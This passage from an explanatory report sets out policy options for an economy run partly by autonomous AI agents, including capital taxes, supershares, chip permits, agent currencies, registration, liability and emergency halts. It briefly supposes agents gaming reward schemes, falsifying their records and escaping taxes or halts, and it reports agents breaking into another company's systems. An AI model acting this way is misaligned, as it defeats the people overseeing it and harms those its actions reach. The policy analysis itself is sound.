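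Taxing agents' capital could stop their share from growing. Suppose agents' wealth would otherwise grow faster than people's by a gap of g a year, the difference that governs the wealth ratio. The government takes a fraction t of agents' capital each year and gives it to people, who invest it. If s is the AI ownership share, then in a year

gain from faster growth = g × s × (1 − s)

loss to the tax = t × s

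The two are equal when

s = 1 − t/g

With a gap of 10%, a 2% tax leaves agents with 80% of all capital in the long run, because at that share they gain 1.6 percentage points a year and lose the same amount to the tax. A 5% tax leaves them with 50%, and a tax of 10% or more drives their share towards zero. These taxes are on capital, not profits, so if agents earned 15% on their capital, a 5% tax would take a third of their income.

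The formula assumes that people save the payments. If they spend everything, a 5% tax only narrows the gap to 5%. Agents that start with 1% of all capital then take 92 years instead of 46 to own half of it, and after that their share keeps rising. A basic income can therefore make people comfortable without protecting their share of capital.

The government could tax all capital at the same rate and pay the proceeds only to people, so it wouldn't have to work out which capital belonged to agents. The tax that people paid would go back to people as a group, and agents would still lose t × s. Officials would only have to make sure that each recipient was a real person who hadn't registered more than once. Tomašev and colleagues describe some ways to check this, including iris scans and networks in which verified people vouch for others.

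Capital can leave the country to avoid a tax, and Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting unless governments cooperate. Even a small untaxed share would eventually matter, because untaxed capital grows faster. If agents put a tenth of their capital beyond the reach of a 5% tax, that tenth would grow as large as the taxed portion in about 44 years, and most of their capital would be untaxed after that.

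Sharing out the capital itself would avoid the problem of people spending the money. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by M. B. Garman (2025) in which large companies would give some of their shares to a public fund, and the fund would issue everyone equal "supershares" that they couldn't sell. If every company had to hand over a fifth of its shares, people would own a fifth of any new capital a company bought with its profits. An agent that used its dividends to start another company would have to hand over a fifth of that one too. People's share would not fall below 20%, even if they spent every dividend.

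Agents might avoid the rule by running thousands of companies too small for it to cover, or by moving abroad. Garman proposes to counter capital flight by basing each company's contribution on its domestic sales. That should work for a company that sells phones to households, but less well for mines and robot factories that sell to one another, because their customers could move abroad too.

Some taxes would fail even if nobody moved abroad to avoid them. Growiec and colleagues expect software to earn almost nothing once hardware is the bottleneck, so a "token tax" on the use of AI models would raise less and less. A consumption tax would raise nothing from a steel loop in which nobody consumes. Land is attractive to tax because it can't move abroad, but natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income.

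Larsen and colleagues (2026) would have governments cap the production of robots and AI chips and auction permits to build them, a plan Growiec and colleagues also discuss. The proceeds would fund a "Citizen's Dividend" for everyone. Companies would pay before building anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax. But a cap can greatly slow growth. Without one, a hundred robots in the steel loop build 30 more each year while 10 wear out. If the government sold only 15 permits a year for every hundred robots, annual growth would fall from 20% to 5%, and after 25 years there would be about 340 robots instead of 9,500. A neighbouring country that started with a tenth as many robots and no cap would overtake the capped country in about 17 years. Larsen and colleagues therefore want countries to agree on the caps.

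### Reserving land and steering technology

Korinek's second option, property reserved for humans, could protect things that factories can't make more of, such as land. In a numerical version of his model, machines that work all the land produce 50 units and support no people. If people own half of the land and keep machines off it, their half supports 50 people and the whole economy produces 30 units. If they own the same half but hire machines to work it, their half supports 78 people and the economy produces 37.5 units.

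Reserving land for humans would support more people if the rule restricted who may own the land but not who may work on it. Total output would fall whether or not the rule also restricted work, but all of the lost output would have gone to machines. A government would also have to stop people from giving up control of their land while remaining its legal owners. For example, an AI agent could offer an owner a large sum for a 999-year lease, much as medieval donors got around the ban on monasteries acquiring land.

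Steering technological development is meant to make competition between people and machines less harsh. In Korinek's model, people do better when machines use less of the scarce resources or need something that only people can do. A government might therefore subsidise chips that use less electricity, or tools that need a human operator. It would have to guess years ahead which inventions would help. Its economy might also fall behind those of countries that didn't do the same, since in Sytsma's median results an economy of independent agents produces about 1.7 times as much by 2045 as one that uses AI only as a tool.

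### A border around agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues treat the boundary between agent markets and the human economy as something people can design. At one extreme, agents spend ordinary dollars wherever they like. At the other, they trade in a sealed simulation, which would be safe but useless. In between, people have to choose what may cross the boundary and who approves it. Risky industries might have to test agents in a sealed market before letting them trade in the human economy.

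One proposal is to give agents a separate currency. They could spend it on computing time, data and one another's services, but could exchange it for dollars only under human supervision. If agents traded a billion credits a day but could exchange only ten million, an error that made them all sell at once would send at most ten million a day into ordinary markets, and people would have time to find the cause. Greece used a similar limit in 2015, when it restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day to slow a run on its banks.

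This would limit the reach of agents' decisions but wouldn't return those decisions to people. It also wouldn't protect a translator outside the market from losing work to agents inside it.

No single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. Each shop gains by taking agents' money directly, and a country with a strict boundary may lose business to a country without one. Tomašev and colleagues see this coordination problem as one reason to expect the open, unplanned market they want to avoid.

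One proposal would use auctions within the border to make agents follow people's priorities. Everyone would get the same number of credits, and their agents would bid for scarce things such as computing time. A billionaire's agent therefore couldn't use its owner's wealth to outbid the others, as it could if bids were in dollars. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 70 for a fast computing slot, and Ben's pays 40 for access to a medical database. If Ana prefers the slot and 30 credits to the database and 60, and Ben prefers the reverse, neither envies the other. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed this "envy test" as a standard of fairness.

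Giving bidders equal credits would not make them equally good at bidding. In Anthropic's trial market, stronger models got better prices for their users, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that the same could happen with equal credits. People without agents would also need some other way to take part. Requiring a person's approval for high bids would return some decisions to people, but it would use up the time that agents are supposed to save.

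In a "mission economy", the public would choose a goal, such as preparing for a pandemic, and agents would earn credits for helping to reach it. If one agent used another's work, part of the credit would pass down the chain. This might reduce the drift in Alexander's hundred layers. The steel company's pay would depend partly on whether the family got to soccer practice, not only on whether the robot maker accepted the steel. But this would require tracing the steel's contribution through every layer, which would be very hard.

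Tomašev and colleagues admit that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas where people have proposed them. Critics they cite warn that governments oversimplify goals, favour particular industries and overlook side effects. Agents could make this worse by earning credits without doing what the public wanted. If a city paid for each tree planted, for example, agents might plant seedlings and never water them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small trials, such as on a university's electricity grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

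### Registration and liability

Before a court or regulator can correct an agent, it has to know which agent caused the harm and who is responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. In the fourth century BCE, China's Qin rulers imposed surnames on their subjects, which made people easier to tax and conscript. Companies must register before they can sue or be sued, but agents have no equivalent requirement.

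Registration could link every agent to a person or company. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that would make this practical. A marketplace or public office signs a credential, the agent presents it before a deal, and the other side checks the signature. If the agent breaks the rules, the issuer can revoke the credential. Governments could also ban trade with unregistered agents, so losing the credential would shut an agent out of legal markets.

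Records of past behaviour help only if an agent can't easily get a new name. If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and its owner can register a replacement for $5, a blacklist does little to deter cheating. Limiting each person to one agent, or requiring a $1,000 deposit, would make cheating less profitable. Hadfield and Koh warn that permanent records could also exclude an agent for ever because of one accident, or steer most business to a few agents with long histories. Agents might also learn to erase or falsify their records.

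Some agents might also need a licence. Hadfield and Koh suggest special training for those that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. Governments could restrict agents to approved platforms where somebody can monitor them.

Liability gives the people behind an agent a financial reason to keep control of it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that Congress and the AI industry disagree about who should pay. In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something. A major AI provider's contract, by contrast, makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A bakery that rents an agent can't inspect or retrain the model, so making the bakery pay gives the company that can fix the fault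 less reason to do so.

A shopping agent, a pricing agent and a delivery agent might together cause harm that none would cause alone, so that no single agent is at fault. Tomašev and colleagues would treat such a group as one accountable entity, as the law treats a company. Courts would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group and how to divide the damages, which would be particularly hard if the agents' owners had never heard of one another.

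Registration is hardest to enforce on the agents that most need correction. An agent that belongs to nobody has no owner to register it, and a fraudster can register an agent under somebody else's name. A ban on dealing with unregistered agents would work on sellers that a government can punish, but unregistered agents could still buy from sellers abroad.

### Emergency halts

Registration helps after something has gone wrong. To limit damage as it happens, Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of oversight. AI systems would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, and automated judges could freeze an account or hold a payment while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases.

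Even very accurate overseers would freeze many honest transactions. Suppose agents make ten million transactions a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. If the overseers catch 99% of the frauds and wrongly flag one honest transaction in a thousand, they flag about 10,100 transactions, of which only 99 are fraudulent. The automated judges would have to release nearly all of the honest ones quickly. If they were too lenient, they would release the frauds as well, and if they referred every doubtful case to people, they would send more cases than people could review.

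Stopping the whole market would cost more. If agents handled a tenth of American output and a halt stopped all of that tenth, each hour would cost about $340 million. An hour's halt would still be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.34% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster. But officials might wait too long, because they would have to explain the cost of every false alarm and nobody could prove that a halt had prevented a disaster.

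A government could limit the economic damage from a halt by stopping agents from making new loans or starting new factories while letting existing orders for food and medicine continue. It would have to sort contracts into these groups in advance, because there would be no time during an emergency. Countries would also need to coordinate halts, since agents might move their business to a market that stayed open.

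### What is in force

By late 2026, most of the controls in use were those companies had built for their own customers or exchanges had built for financial trading. The larger proposals were still bills or ideas.

| Measure | Loss it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and kill switches for customers' agents | Decisions and correction | Available from some companies |
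| Power to freeze USDC in a wallet | Correction | Circle has it |
| Automatic trading halts | Correction | In force on stock and futures exchanges |
| Disclosure of how AI companies assess loss-of-control risks | Correction | Law in California |
| Estonian code for AI agents | Correction | Bill with cabinet approval |
| US security standards, registry and liability rules for agents | Correction | Bills and proposals |
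| Universal basic income | Share | No permanent national programme |
| Tradable permits for robots and AI chips | Share | Proposal |
| Agent currencies and equal-credit auctions | Decisions | Proposals |

Some governments already share out capital or its returns, though not because of AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, which shows how much this kind of income depends on politics. Under a law passed in 2025, the US government offers $1,000 in an investment account to every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The program costs roughly $3.6 billion a year, about as much as the country produces in an hour.

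In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported that House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler were introducing a bill to create new security standards. Companies and government bodies would use these standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents on their networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner has separately proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first.

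These measures would add to fairly limited rules. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September that no general federal law required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour they found in their models if it had not yet caused harm. A new Californian law requires AI companies with revenue above $500 million to publish how they judge the risk of losing control of their systems. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue.

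Estonia's plan deals most directly with identifying agents. A person could register a code for an agent, and online services could then tell whether the person or the agent was acting. The agent would not get a legal identity of its own. The cabinet approved the bill only on 12 November, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), although Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) had made it sound in June as if the codes already existed.

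ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of criticism of the draft. Cybernetica warned that registration achieves nothing unless agents can also prove who they are as securely as people do with their ID cards. An industry association wanted the bill to make clear that a person remains responsible for what their agent does. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, replied that changing the law first would keep it from holding up the technology later.

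At first, only private individuals could register, with one agent each. The one-agent limit would make it harder to escape a bad record, but the scheme would leave out companies, which are likely to own the agents that handle the most money. Registration would also be voluntary. An agent without an owner would have no code, and online services would not have to turn it away.
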